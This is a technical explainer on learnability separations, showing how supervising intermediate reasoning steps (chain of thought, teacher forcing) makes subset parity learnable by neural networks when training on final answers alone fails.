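# How supervising intermediate reasoning steps makes hard tasks learnable

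## What does it mean to supervise the steps of a computation?

Step supervision means training a machine learning system with a signal that covers a computation's intermediate results as well as its final answer. The more common alternative, end-to-end supervision, provides only inputs and final answers. For many tasks, the choice mainly affects the resources needed for training. For some, it determines whether any practical training procedure works at all. There are proofs of this in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples. Such a proof establishes a learnability separation, meaning that the task is efficiently learnable with one kind of training signal but not with another.

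### Learning from examples

A learning task consists of an unknown target function, a source of inputs and a standard of success. The usual formal version comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and Rivest and Sloan (1988) explain it plainly in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. The inputs come at random from a distribution that the learner does not know. The learner receives each input together with the target's output and must produce a rule. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples, and the ε allows for inputs too rare to appear in training. The learner must also finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time may grow like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³, but not like 2ⁿ.

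Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Because it uses only the slope at the current parameter values, it makes little progress when the loss is almost flat around the starting point, even if a good solution exists elsewhere.

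A task can be hard to learn because there is too little data or too little computing time. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy when computing time is unlimited. A task is computationally hard when there is enough data but no known or possible fast algorithm can learn from it. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) give an example where the obstacle is computing time rather than data. At each of T steps, a rule computes a weighted sum of the last d bits of a string, then appends 1 to the string if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. On the order of d²/ε pairs of inputs and final answers contain enough information to learn to predict the final answer, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to do so from those pairs.

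### One example with two kinds of label

The standard test case is subset parity: does a hidden set of k of the d input bits contain an odd or an even number of ones? Let d be 8 and k be 4, let the hidden set be positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, and write 1 for odd and 0 for even. On the input 11011001 the four hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Three of them are ones, so the answer is 1. Under end-to-end supervision the training example is just the pair

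11011001 → 1

and the learner has to work out from many such pairs which positions matter.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, split the same task into a tree of pairwise parities. Neighbouring hidden bits form pairs, each pair has a parity, and the parities combine in pairs until one value remains:

```
            1              positions 2, 3, 5, 8
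          /   \
        1       0          positions 2, 3  and  5, 8
       / \     / \
      1   0   1   1        bits 2, 3, 5, 8
```

Reading the tree from the lowest parities upward gives the step-supervised version of the example:

11011001 → 1, 0, 1

The last symbol is the old answer, and the two before it are new. A hidden set of k bits needs k − 1 such steps, each using only two earlier values.

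Counting the candidates shows why this might help. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and 35 of them give the answer 1 on this input, so the end-to-end example eliminates half of the candidates. The first step label concerns only two positions, and there are only 28 possible pairs. At 256 bits with 128 of them hidden, there are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ possible hidden sets but still only 32,640 pairs. However, a large number of candidates does not by itself make a task hard. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) points out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds the hidden set from roughly d examples in roughly d³ operations. The hardness proofs for parity concern learners that work from averages over the data, as gradient descent does.

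The tree is one of several decompositions of the task, or ways to split it into simple steps. Another decomposition pairs position 2 with 5 and position 3 with 8, and reaches the same answer through the chain 0, 1, 1.

### Worked chains and judgements of steps

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it. A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer. Joshi and colleagues formalize this with a next-token generator, a function f that maps a string to its next symbol. Applying f once turns x into the longer string [x, f(x)]. After T applications, the string has T new symbols, and the last one is the answer. In the parity example, f maps 11011001 to 1, then 110110011 to 0, then 1101100110 to 1. End-to-end supervision provides only x and the last symbol, while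 chain supervision also provides the symbols in between, which turns one difficult prediction into T predictions that may each be easy.

Training on such chains normally uses teacher forcing, in which the model learns each step from the correct earlier steps rather than its own. When it learns to predict the third parity, it receives 1 and 0 as the first two, even if it would have written 1 and 1. Its early mistakes therefore don't interfere with learning the later steps. In use, however, the model has to continue from its own output, including mistakes that were absent from the chains it was trained on. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. Wies and colleagues bound its effect by noting that a chain can go wrong only if some step goes wrong first, so the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates under teacher forcing. With 127 steps that each fail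 once in 10,000 cases, the final answer fails in at most 1.27% of cases, which is tolerable but requires the individual steps to be very reliable.

In one form of step supervision, a teacher writes worked chains like this one and the model imitates them. In the other, the model writes the chain and a supervisor judges its steps. Suppose the model writes 1, 1, 0 for the example above. The first step is right and the second is wrong. The third follows correctly from 1 and 1 but is not the parity of the hidden set, so the supervisor needs a rule for steps that reason correctly from a false premise. Judging a step can also give the model less information than showing it the right one. The model can infer the right value from the verdict "wrong" when a step is a single bit, but when a step is a line of a mathematical argument, it still has to find a better line by itself.

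The literature uses "process supervision" both for training on worked chains and for judging steps that a model wrote. Kim and Suzuki use it as another name for teacher forcing, but in the same paper they cite experiments by Lightman and colleagues in which people judged a language model's steps. Process supervision clearly outperformed supervision of outcomes in those experiments. Most of the proofs concern worked chains, and they do not automatically carry over to judgements.

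With outcome reward, the model writes a chain and an answer, and the reward depends only on the answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the parity example, the chain 0, 1, 1 gets full reward. Both of its intermediate steps are wrong under the tree above, with errors that cancel, but every step is right under the other pairing. The reward is the same either way, so it doesn't distinguish errors that happen to cancel from a valid alternative method.

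### What a model can express and what training finds

A network can fail to learn a task because no parameter setting computes the target, which is a limit of expressivity, or because such a setting exists but training does not reach it, which is a limit of learnability. Parity is hard mainly for the second reason.

The evidence concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models, which process their input in successive layers. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, showed that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity for inputs of every length, and that two are enough. Their argument uses sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped. The parity of n bits has sensitivity n on every input, while the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows no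 faster than about √n. The known two-layer solutions rely on impractical design features, but the paper also constructs a four-layer solution without them.

Although a small transformer can represent parity, transformers trained on it still fail in practice. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric reason in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They proved that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters almost surely computes a function with many inputs of low sensitivity, where flipping any one bit changes little or nothing. Parity has no inputs of sensitivity zero, and neither does subset parity, since flipping any of the k hidden bits always changes the answer. The parameter settings that compute such functions therefore fill a region of zero volume, which a random starting point almost surely misses.

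Kövér and colleagues call these functions provably unlearnable, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem describes the model at the start of training and does not cover what gradient descent does afterward. The evidence that the bias toward low sensitivity persists after training comes from experiments. The theorem also concerns a fixed transformer on ever longer inputs, where it rules out even the function that copies the first bit. It explains a tendency toward low sensitivity, but does not show that a transformer can't learn the parity of eight bits.

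Chains of thought also change which computations a transformer can express. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this for mathematical and decision-making problems, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that somewhat idealised transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them, and supervising the steps can help it do so.

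### Where the idea came from

Animal trainers have long taught complex behaviour through easier intermediate tasks. In learning theory the idea goes back at least to Rivest and Sloan. Valiant had given evidence that arbitrary Boolean circuits are infeasible to learn from examples, and they wanted a way around this difficulty. Their teacher breaks the target into sub-concepts, one for each gate of the circuit, and teaches one per lesson. Their example is a simplified tax rule for who counts as a dependent. The teacher starts with pieces such as "is my child or my parent" and "is under 19 or in college", then combines these, and reaches the full rule at the seventh step.

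Each lesson supplies labels only for its own sub-concept, so for the earlier ones the learner has to rely on its own rules, which may be slightly wrong. Rivest and Sloan's algorithm therefore keeps every candidate rule that fits the data so far and uses a new example only when all the candidates for each earlier sub-concept agree on it. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The resulting program outputs "I don't know" on the rare inputs where its candidates disagree, and is otherwise always right.

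They also considered labelling every sub-concept on every example, but dismissed this as "easy but trivial" because it demands so much extra help from the teacher. The step-supervised parity example and most of the later theory use this format. Learning from such labels is trivial for an algorithm that can check which earlier values each value depends on, but showing that a neural network can do it under gradient descent required a proof.

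Experiments came before the proof. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, made images of 64 × 64 black and white pixels, each containing three simple shapes at varying rotations and sizes. The task was to say whether all three shapes were the same. One network had a lower part that examined the image in 64 patches and an upper part that combined the results. In the version with hints, they first trained the lower part to name the shape in each patch, or to report that the patch was empty. With 80,000 training images the test errors were:

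| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 0.01% |
| Same structure, no hints | 12.4% |
| Same structure, no hints, enlarged and extensively tuned | 6.7% |
| Most standard methods, including support vector machines and decision trees | about 50%, no better than guessing |

The hints also worked as a starting point. After a single pass through 40,000 images with hints, the network still had a test error of 39%. Gülçehre and Bengio then removed the hints and trained it on final answers alone, and the error reached zero within 18 more passes. The same architecture did not reach zero from a random start. It could express the solution, but it needed a starting point from which training could find it, and the hints supplied one. This does not mean the task is impossible to learn without hints, since the error without them fell from 48.6% to 12.4% as the training set grew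 from 20,000 to 80,000 images, and tuning nearly halved it again.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) studied this question for self-driving cars, where the tolerable failure rate ε is tiny, in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Checking that an end-to-end system fails no more often than ε takes on the order of 1/ε test examples, because a much smaller test would be expected to show no failures. Suppose an accident happens only when three components fail together, two of which might be a camera-based detector and a radar-based one. If each fails about once in a million cases, and earlier failures raise the chance of the next by at most 10%, the joint failure rate is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing the components separately takes millions of examples, instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ needed to test the whole system.

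Nearly all of that saving depends on the assumption that the failures are almost independent, which would not hold if fog blinded several sensors at once. The argument is also about the data needed to validate a system, not whether gradient descent can train one. Wies and colleagues made the same point about this work when they presented their own theorem, which was the first to show that a neural network can use step labels to learn a task that is unlearnable without them.

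## Why is parity so hard to learn from final answers?

The negative half of that theorem relies on the fact that any two parities over different hidden sets agree on exactly half of all inputs.

Suppose the true set is positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 of an eight-bit input, and a learner guesses 2, 3, 5 and 7. The 256 possible inputs form 128 pairs that differ only in bit 8. Within each pair, the true answer changes and the guessed answer stays the same, so the guess is right for exactly one of the two inputs. The same argument covers any two different sets, because at least one position belongs to only one of them.

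In parity, a guess with three of its four positions right scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right. In most learning problems, a partly correct rule gives partly correct answers, so the learner can tell that it is getting closer. With parity, the score stays at 50% until every position is right, so a learner that scores one guess at a time can do no better than try the possible sets of positions one by one.

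### How much of the gradient depends on the hidden set

A neural network follows the slope of the loss instead of testing hidden sets one at a time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that for parity, this slope contains very little information about the hidden set, though for other tasks it might contain more than a score does.

Their argument is easiest to follow with −1 in place of every 1 bit and +1 in place of every 0 bit. A parity is then the product of the hidden bits, +1 for even and −1 for odd. Let h(x) be the true parity, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the list of slopes of that output, one for each parameter. With E for the average over all inputs, the gradient of the squared loss ½(p − h)² is

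∇F = E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

The first term is the same for every hidden set, so all the gradient's information about the target is in the second term. For each parameter j, the second term has one number, the correlation E[h(x) gⱼ(x)] between the parity and the slope for that parameter.

Because two different parities agree on half the inputs, the average of their product is zero. This makes them behave like perpendicular axes in a space of functions, and gⱼ is a vector in that space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its components along the axes can't add up to more than its own squared length:

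Σₕ E[h(x) gⱼ(x)]² ≤ E[gⱼ(x)²]

The left side is a sum over all |H| candidate parities, so the average term is at most 1/|H| times the right side. Summing this bound over the parameters proves the theorem that the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most G²/|H|, where G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of g(x).

For 15 hidden bits out of 30, |H| is 155,117,520. Its square root is about 12,450, so the informative part of the gradient typically has a length of at most G/12,450. For 30 hidden bits out of 60, the limit is about G/344,000,000. In practice a network estimates its gradient from a batch of random examples, and with n examples the sampling error is roughly G/√n. With 15 hidden bits out of 30, a batch of 1,000 gives an error nearly 400 times as large as the informative part, and it would take about 155 million examples to reduce the error to the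 same size.

The bound holds for every architecture and parameter setting, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks. But it is an average over targets, so a network can have a strong signal for one hidden set if the signal is weak for nearly all the others.

### From a weak signal to a failed training run

Wies and colleagues used a 2018 theorem by Shamir to show that the weak signals at each step don't add up to a useful one over many steps. The theorem assumes a training procedure that receives each gradient with an error of up to ε. Whenever the true gradient lies within ε of the average over all candidate targets, the procedure receives that average instead. By the variance bound, a given step reveals any information about the target for at most a fraction G²/(|H|ε²) of targets. For all the other targets, the procedure follows the same path and ends with the same network, which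 cannot match more than one of them.

Wies and colleagues concluded that with d/2 hidden bits, gradients of polynomial size and a polynomial number of steps, the final error rate is exponentially close to 50% for all but an exponentially small share of targets. This holds even when the errors in the gradient are as small as about e^(−d/3).

This guarantee is weak for small inputs. For 15 hidden bits out of 30, with G equal to 1 and an error of 1/537, each step can provide information for at most one target in 537, so the theorem rules out success only for runs of up to a few hundred steps. At 60 bits, that fraction is about one in 490,000, and it keeps shrinking exponentially as the number of bits grows.

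Wies and colleagues stated their theorem for any approximation of the required accuracy, but Kim and Suzuki point out that it holds only for certain adversarial errors, chosen to hide the target. Errors from rounding and random sampling are not chosen this way.

### Learners that see only averages

Gradient descent is one of many methods that use data only through averages. The computer scientist Michael Kearns devised the statistical query model, which covers all of these methods. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys it. A statistical query learner submits a yes-or-no question about an example, such as "does the label equal bit 3?", together with a tolerance τ. It receives the average answer over the whole distribution, with an error of up to τ in either direction, and has no access to individual examples.

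Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query learner can learn parities, and Blum, Furst and colleagues generalized the result in 1994. If a class contains D nearly uncorrelated functions, a learner whose tolerance is always at least τ needs at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries. With a tolerance of 1/100, the learner needs at least about 7,750 queries to learn a parity of 15 hidden bits out of 30, and about 6 × 10¹² for 30 out of 60.

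By Pythagoras's theorem, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with any one query. With τ = 0.01, if the reply is always "no correlation", each query eliminates at most 10,000 of the 155 million candidates. The proof is unconditional, unlike hardness results that assume P ≠ NP or the security of some cipher.

Learning remains hard even without adversarial errors. Reyzin also describes a version by Yang in which each reply is the actual average over a fresh random sample. To learn a class with D nearly uncorrelated functions, such a learner needs a total number of examples at least proportional to D.

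Gaussian elimination escapes the bound because it works on individual examples. It breaks down when some labels are wrong, but statistical query learners can fail even on problems that are efficiently learnable from noisy labels. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, showed this for parities confined to roughly the first log d × log log d input bits. An efficient algorithm learns these parities even when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, yet no efficient statistical query learner can.

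### Finite training sets

The gradient argument relies on an average over all 2ᵈ inputs, but real training often reuses a fixed set of n examples. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, but on a fixed set their correlation is typically about 1/√n. These chance differences might help a learner tell the candidates apart.

Kim and Suzuki extended the impossibility result to this case, for hidden sets that make up a constant fraction of the d bits. Their theorem covers any model that processes each example separately and any algorithm that receives approximate gradients of the average loss. It has two parts:

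- If n is exponentially large in d, an algorithm that requests polynomially many gradients ends with an expected squared loss exponentially close to 1. A model that outputs 0 for every input also has a loss of 1.
- If n is only polynomial, the guarantee is polynomial too. Suppose the model's gradients have length at most dᵃ, the approximation error is d⁻ᵇ, and the algorithm requests dᶜ gradients. The loss then stays within about d⁻ʳ of 1, provided that n is at least d^(4a+4b+2c+2r+1).

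Counterintuitively, the guarantee becomes stronger as the training set grows, because more examples shrink the accidental correlations and, with them, the differences between candidates that a learner could exploit. As in the earlier theorem, the approximation errors are adversarial.

The exponents in the second part are large. With gradients of length √d and an approximation error of d^(−2.5), the theorem rules out success within d steps only if there are more than d¹⁵ examples. For 64-bit inputs that is 2⁹⁰ examples, although only 2⁶⁴ different inputs exist. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, and we can conclude little from it about training sets of ordinary size.

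For those, the evidence is experimental. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one wide hidden layer on random parities and saw no progress beyond guessing once d reached about 30. Wies and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on final answers alone, with half of the input bits hidden, and counted the steps until its accuracy on new inputs passed 60%:

| Input bits | Possible hidden sets | Training steps (mean of three runs) |
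|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 185 |
| 10 | 252 | 843 |
| 12 | 924 | 4,049 |
| 14 | 3,432 | 31,160 |
| 16 | 12,870 | 211,660 |
| 18 | 48,620 | 1,534,000 |
| 32 | 601,080,390 | no learning after more than 2 million |

As the input grew from 8 to 18 bits, the number of candidates grew about 700-fold and the training time about 8,300-fold. A shortage of data does not explain the longer training, because only 262,144 different 18-bit inputs exist and the 18-bit runs processed about 49 million examples on average, at 32 per step.

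### Batch size and specially built networks

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the adversarial errors with random noise. They found that the outcome depends on the batch size m, the number of examples that each gradient averages over. For a target chosen at random from a class, the error rate of the trained network satisfies

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

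Here σ is the size of the noise, and J is the total length of the gradients that the same training procedure would produce on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two random targets, which is 1/|H| for parities. When m and |H| are both very large compared with J/σ, the network does barely better than guessing, whatever its architecture and starting parameters. When m is 1, the formula puts no limit on how well the network can do.

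Learning is possible at that batch size. Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters after each example or small batch, and Abbe and Sandon designed networks in which successive updates carry out the steps of any efficient learning algorithm. They choose the architecture and starting parameters without knowing the hidden set. If the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parity in polynomial time, even with a limited amount of noise in the gradients. This works because the gradient for a single example is a long list of numbers that can encode the whole example, information that is lost when gradients are averaged over a large batch.

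An online essay, *The subset parity learning problem*, overlooks this exception when it extends the impossibility to every architecture, starting point and batch size. Its conclusion depends on the informal proof's assumption that updates use only averaged information. The essay correctly limits the result to gradient updates on parity examples. A language model that has learned algebra from other texts might find the hidden set by reasoning about the examples, without any updates.

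These specially built networks are a theoretical device, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use one instead of the algorithm it imitates. But because such networks exist, any proof that a problem is hard for stochastic gradient descent has to restrict the network or the training method.

### Parities that are known in advance

The results so far apply when the hidden set is chosen at random. They don't explain why standard networks also struggle with a fixed parity, such as the parity of all d bits. Hardness is difficult to define for a fixed parity because an algorithm could have the answer built in. A proof of hardness therefore has to specify the kind of network and how it is trained.

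Shoshani and Shamir (2025) gave such a proof in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input bits plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training starts from random Gaussian parameters and adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step, so the errors are not adversarial. For any parity over k bits, the loss stays within e^(−k/18) of its value for a useless network, unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponential in k. A network of this kind with k + 1 units can compute the parity exactly, so the failure comes from the training.

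The gradient for each unit depends on how strongly the parity correlates with a threshold function, which is 1 when the unit's weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for random weights the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). The gradient is therefore much smaller than the noise almost everywhere, so the parameters drift at random. The correlation can be much larger, on the order of 1/√k, if a unit has equal weights on the k bits and zero weight elsewhere, but random initialization is very unlikely to produce weights close to these.

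The constants in the theorem are loose. For a run of 1,000 steps, it guarantees nothing unless k exceeds about 125, and its other conditions usually require an even larger k. Real networks fail at much smaller values of k. The proof also uses a loss that only rewards correlation with the target. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir could analyze only a single unit.

Whether parity is hard for stochastic gradient descent remains an open question, although researchers conjecture that it is for an extremely broad class of architectures. There are exceptions, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one element at a time, can learn even the full parity.

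### Small hidden sets

When k is small and fixed, there are only about dᵏ/k! candidates, which is polynomial in d. For example, there are 27,405 ways to choose 4 hidden bits out of 30. The lower bound for statistical query learners is milder as a result, growing roughly as dᵏ, and ordinary networks come fairly close to it.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested inputs of d = 10, 20 and 30 bits, with the parity computed over a hidden subset of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits. They varied the architecture, starting distribution, loss function and batch size. In every main configuration, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 20% of the runs learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps. Transformers did so too, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k.

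In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. A random search could produce a similar drop, but it would also sometimes succeed almost at once, and over a million trials Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting parameters, and much less on which examples the network saw.

One explanation is that the network makes steady progress that doesn't show up in the error rate. The gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the product of that bit and the parity, which is itself a parity. If bit i is one of the k hidden bits, it cancels out and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. With suitable starting weights, a threshold function correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the gradient is slightly larger for the hidden bits. Repeated updates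 amplify the difference until the network's output begins to match the target.

This does not contradict the variance bound, because the difference shrinks rapidly as k grows. For a two-layer network of width about 2ᵏ, Barak and colleagues proved that the number of updates needn't grow with d, but each update then needs a batch whose size is d to a power proportional to k. In experiments on larger inputs, the computation needed rose faster than the power law fitted to the small cases. The nontrivial case that needs the least computation is k = 2, the size of every step in the tree of pairwise parities.

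## How do step labels make parity easy?

Step labels let a learner find the hidden set one step at a time, by identifying the two earlier values that each step combines. When the hidden set contains 15 of 30 bits, there are 155,117,520 possible sets, but only 435 possible pairs for the first step. Later steps have more candidates because they can also use the results of earlier steps. The fourteenth and last step has 903 possible pairs, drawn from 43 earlier values, and all fourteen steps together have 9,184.

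Averages over the data reveal little about a large parity, but they are enough to identify a pair. If a learner guesses the right pair for a step, the parity of that pair matches the step label on every example. If either position is wrong, it matches on half of them. A statistical query learner can find the right pair for the first step with 435 queries, even if each reply is off by 0.2. Twenty examples are also almost always enough to find it, since the chance that any of the 434 wrong pairs matches every label is about 0.04%.

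A proof for neural networks has to show that gradient descent finds the right pairs, because a network doesn't go through a list of them. The existing proofs cover different networks and differ in how much of the solution they build in from the start.

### A recurrent network with teacher forcing

The first proof, by Wies and colleagues, concerns an Elman network, a simple type of recurrent network. It reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a list of m numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at every token:

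hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + A eₜ)

Here eₜ encodes whether token t is 0 or 1. The prediction for the next step is the sign of a weighted sum of the hidden state, with weights B. Training changes only the matrix W, while A, B and the starting state keep their random initial values. The network reads the d input bits followed by the values in the tree of pairwise parities. The loss counts only its predictions of those tree values.

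Wies and colleagues built on a 2021 theorem by Wang and colleagues about what such a network can learn. The theorem covers targets computed by taking a weighted sum of N of the tokens, applying a polynomial to it, and keeping the sign of the result. Its bound on the number of updates needed grows polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with N and the degree of the polynomial.

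A parity of two bits has this form, with N = 2 and a polynomial of degree 2. Let s be the number of ones among the two bits. The polynomial 2s² − 4s + 1 equals 1 when s is 0, −1 when s is 1, and 1 when s is 2, so its sign gives the parity. (The paper's coefficients contain an arithmetic error, but this polynomial works in the proof.) A straight line cannot go down and then up, so no polynomial of lower degree works. For k bits, the parity changes k times as s goes from 0 to k, so a polynomial in s whose sign matches the parity must have degree at least k.

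With step labels, N and the degree therefore stay at 2 however long the input is. Without them, the only target is the final answer, which depends on d/2 bits, and the guarantee becomes exponential. The evidence that end-to-end training fails comes from a separate argument that the gradient contains almost no information about the hidden set. The exponential guarantee alone would not prove failure, because training can perform well even when its guarantee is weak.

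The positive theorem relies on a very wide network. When m is large enough, some W very close to the random starting point fits the targets. Over such a short distance, the network's outputs change almost linearly with W, so training resembles fitting a linear model, which gradient descent does reliably.

The number of updates is polynomial but enormous. The main text gives the complexity of the step-by-step task as order d, but the formula in the appendix gives roughly T²⁴ for a sequence of length T, and the number of updates grows with the square of that. In the eight-bit example, T is 10, so the theorem guarantees learning only after about 10⁴⁸ updates, although there are only 256 different inputs. The theorem establishes polynomial growth, which is all a learnability separation requires, but it doesn't indicate how long a real network would need.

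Wies and colleagues also extended the theorem to full gradient descent with small errors in the gradients. This makes the comparison fair, because their impossibility result covers that kind of training but not stochastic gradient descent.

### From correct steps to a correct answer

Wang and colleagues' theorem covers the steps only under teacher forcing. Wies and colleagues extended the guarantee to a network that runs on its own output, using their bound on exposure bias. Under this bound, the answer's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates.

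The bound holds for any weights, and the argument for it doesn't depend on the network being recurrent. Reducing the error in the answer to ε requires an average error of ε divided by the number of steps. In theory, this requirement is mild because the number of steps is polynomial in d.

However, the bound soon becomes useless as steps get less accurate. If each of 127 steps fails 1% of the time, the bound is above 100%. The actual error rate would also be high. In a parity tree, one wrong step flips the final answer and a second flips it back. If the errors were independent, the answer would be wrong about 46% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

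### One update of a transformer

Kim and Suzuki proved a much sharper result for a one-layer transformer. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compute each new token from a weighted average of earlier ones. The weights normally depend on both the tokens and their positions, but in this model they depend only on position. For step m, each earlier position j has an adjustable score w(j, m). The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, giving exponentially more weight to higher scores.

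As in the gradient argument, bits are +1 or −1 and parities are products. The model takes the weighted average z of the earlier values and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If two bits a and b have weight ½ each, their average is 1 or −1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ, so φ returns their product ab. The model can therefore compute the parity of any pair from the start, and only has to learn which pair to use at each step.

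At first all scores are equal, so z is the plain average of the m − 1 earlier values and is usually close to zero. There φ(z) is roughly −1 + cz², where c is a constant, and its slope is 2cz. Write xₘ for the correct value of step m and xⱼ for the value at position j. The part of the gradient that tells the positions apart is

−(2c/(m − 1)) × (average over the examples of xₘ · z · xⱼ)

Because z is an average, xₘ · z · xⱼ is the average of the triple products xₘ · xᵢ · xⱼ over all earlier positions i. If i and j are the right pair, xᵢxⱼ equals xₘ and the triple product is 1 on every example. For any other i and j, the triple product is the parity of some non-empty set of input bits, which averages to zero. The gradient therefore raises the scores of the two right positions by an amount proportional to 2c/(m − 1)² and leaves the others almost unchanged.

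φ must be curved for this to work. If φ were a straight line, its slope would be constant and the gradient would contain only products of two values, xₘ · xⱼ. These average to zero even for the right positions, because a pair's parity is uncorrelated with either bit alone.

On a finite training set of n examples, the other triple products average to about 1/√n instead of exactly zero. The right pair supplies only one of the m − 1 terms in the average, so it contributes about 1/d. The 1/√n noise has to be smaller than 1/d, so the theorem requires slightly more than d² examples, or d^(2+ε) for some ε above zero.

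The update then uses a learning rate slightly above d² to make up for the small gradient. This raises the two correct scores well above the others, and softmax amplifies the gap. With 30 positions, a gap of 10 leaves the other 28 with a combined weight of about 0.06%. All k − 1 steps learn their pairs in the same update, because each has its own scores and teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier values.

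After this single update, the model can write the whole chain by itself. For any hidden set, its largest error on new inputs is at most of order d^(−ε/8), with probability approaching 1 as d grows. Errors in earlier steps don't build up because φ is flat at −1, 0 and 1, so a small error in the average entering φ changes the output by only about the square of that error. The theorem also holds when the gradient has errors of up to about d^(−2−ε/8), even adversarial ones.

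The size of the proven gap depends on the amount of data. Kim and Suzuki prove that, at the same gradient precision, learning from final answers alone requires more than about d^(ε/4) gradients when there are d^(11+ε) examples. With d¹⁵ examples, learning therefore takes one update with step labels and more than about d without them. With exponentially many examples, the gap is exponential. With only a little more than d² examples, step labels still provably work, but the theorem does not rule out success without them.

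The model has little to learn besides which bits to pair. Its φ is fixed to suit parities of two bits, its attention ignores the content of the tokens, and its layer passes the bits on unchanged. The proof therefore shows that step labels let gradient descent find the right positions in a network already built to combine the bits at those positions.

### Training on the model's own chain

Kim and Suzuki also considered training without teacher forcing, where the model writes the whole chain and each step depends on its earlier outputs. The untrained model outputs values close to −1 for nearly every input, since φ(0) = −1. Later steps then combine these meaningless values, and the errors can grow exponentially along the chain and hide the useful part of the gradient. The proof makes three changes to prevent this.

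The model can generate the tree one level at a time, with each step attending only to values from lower levels. A chain for 32 hidden bits then takes 5 rounds instead of 31 steps, and errors have fewer chances to spread.

The second change is a filter. Alongside the training examples, the model processes a set of random bit strings that have no labels. A real parity equals +1 on about half of them. If any step on the level below gives almost exactly −1 on all of these strings, it has not learned anything yet, and the filter sets everything that depends on that level to zero. The third change rounds every score to the nearest integer after each update, which removes small errors.

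With these changes, training solves one level of the tree per update. The lowest level learns from the input bits. Once its outputs begin to vary, the filter lets the next level learn from them, and so on up the tree. The model learns the parity in log₂ k updates, again from slightly more than d² labelled examples.

This result drops teacher forcing, but the loss still compares every intermediate value on the original examples with its step label. Only the extra strings are unlabelled, and they contain no information about which bits are in the hidden set. Kim and Suzuki compare the filter to self-consistency checks on language models' reasoning, but it detects only steps that are stuck at one value, so it would miss a step that computed the parity of the wrong two bits.

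### A chain that adds one bit at a time

In the tree, each step has to find two positions at once. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different decomposition, in which the chain keeps a running parity, starting from 0, and adds one hidden bit per step. For the input 11011001 with hidden positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1. The bits can be added in any order, as long as the order is the same in every example.

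Each token now depends on only the previous token and one input bit, which Wen and colleagues call sparse dependence. With 30 input bits, each step has only 30 candidates for that bit, instead of 435 candidate pairs. The signal is also simpler, because the next token equals the hidden bit when the current token is 0 and the opposite of the hidden bit when the current token is 1. Once the network treats these two cases separately, a single position correlates perfectly with the next token and the other input bits are irrelevant.

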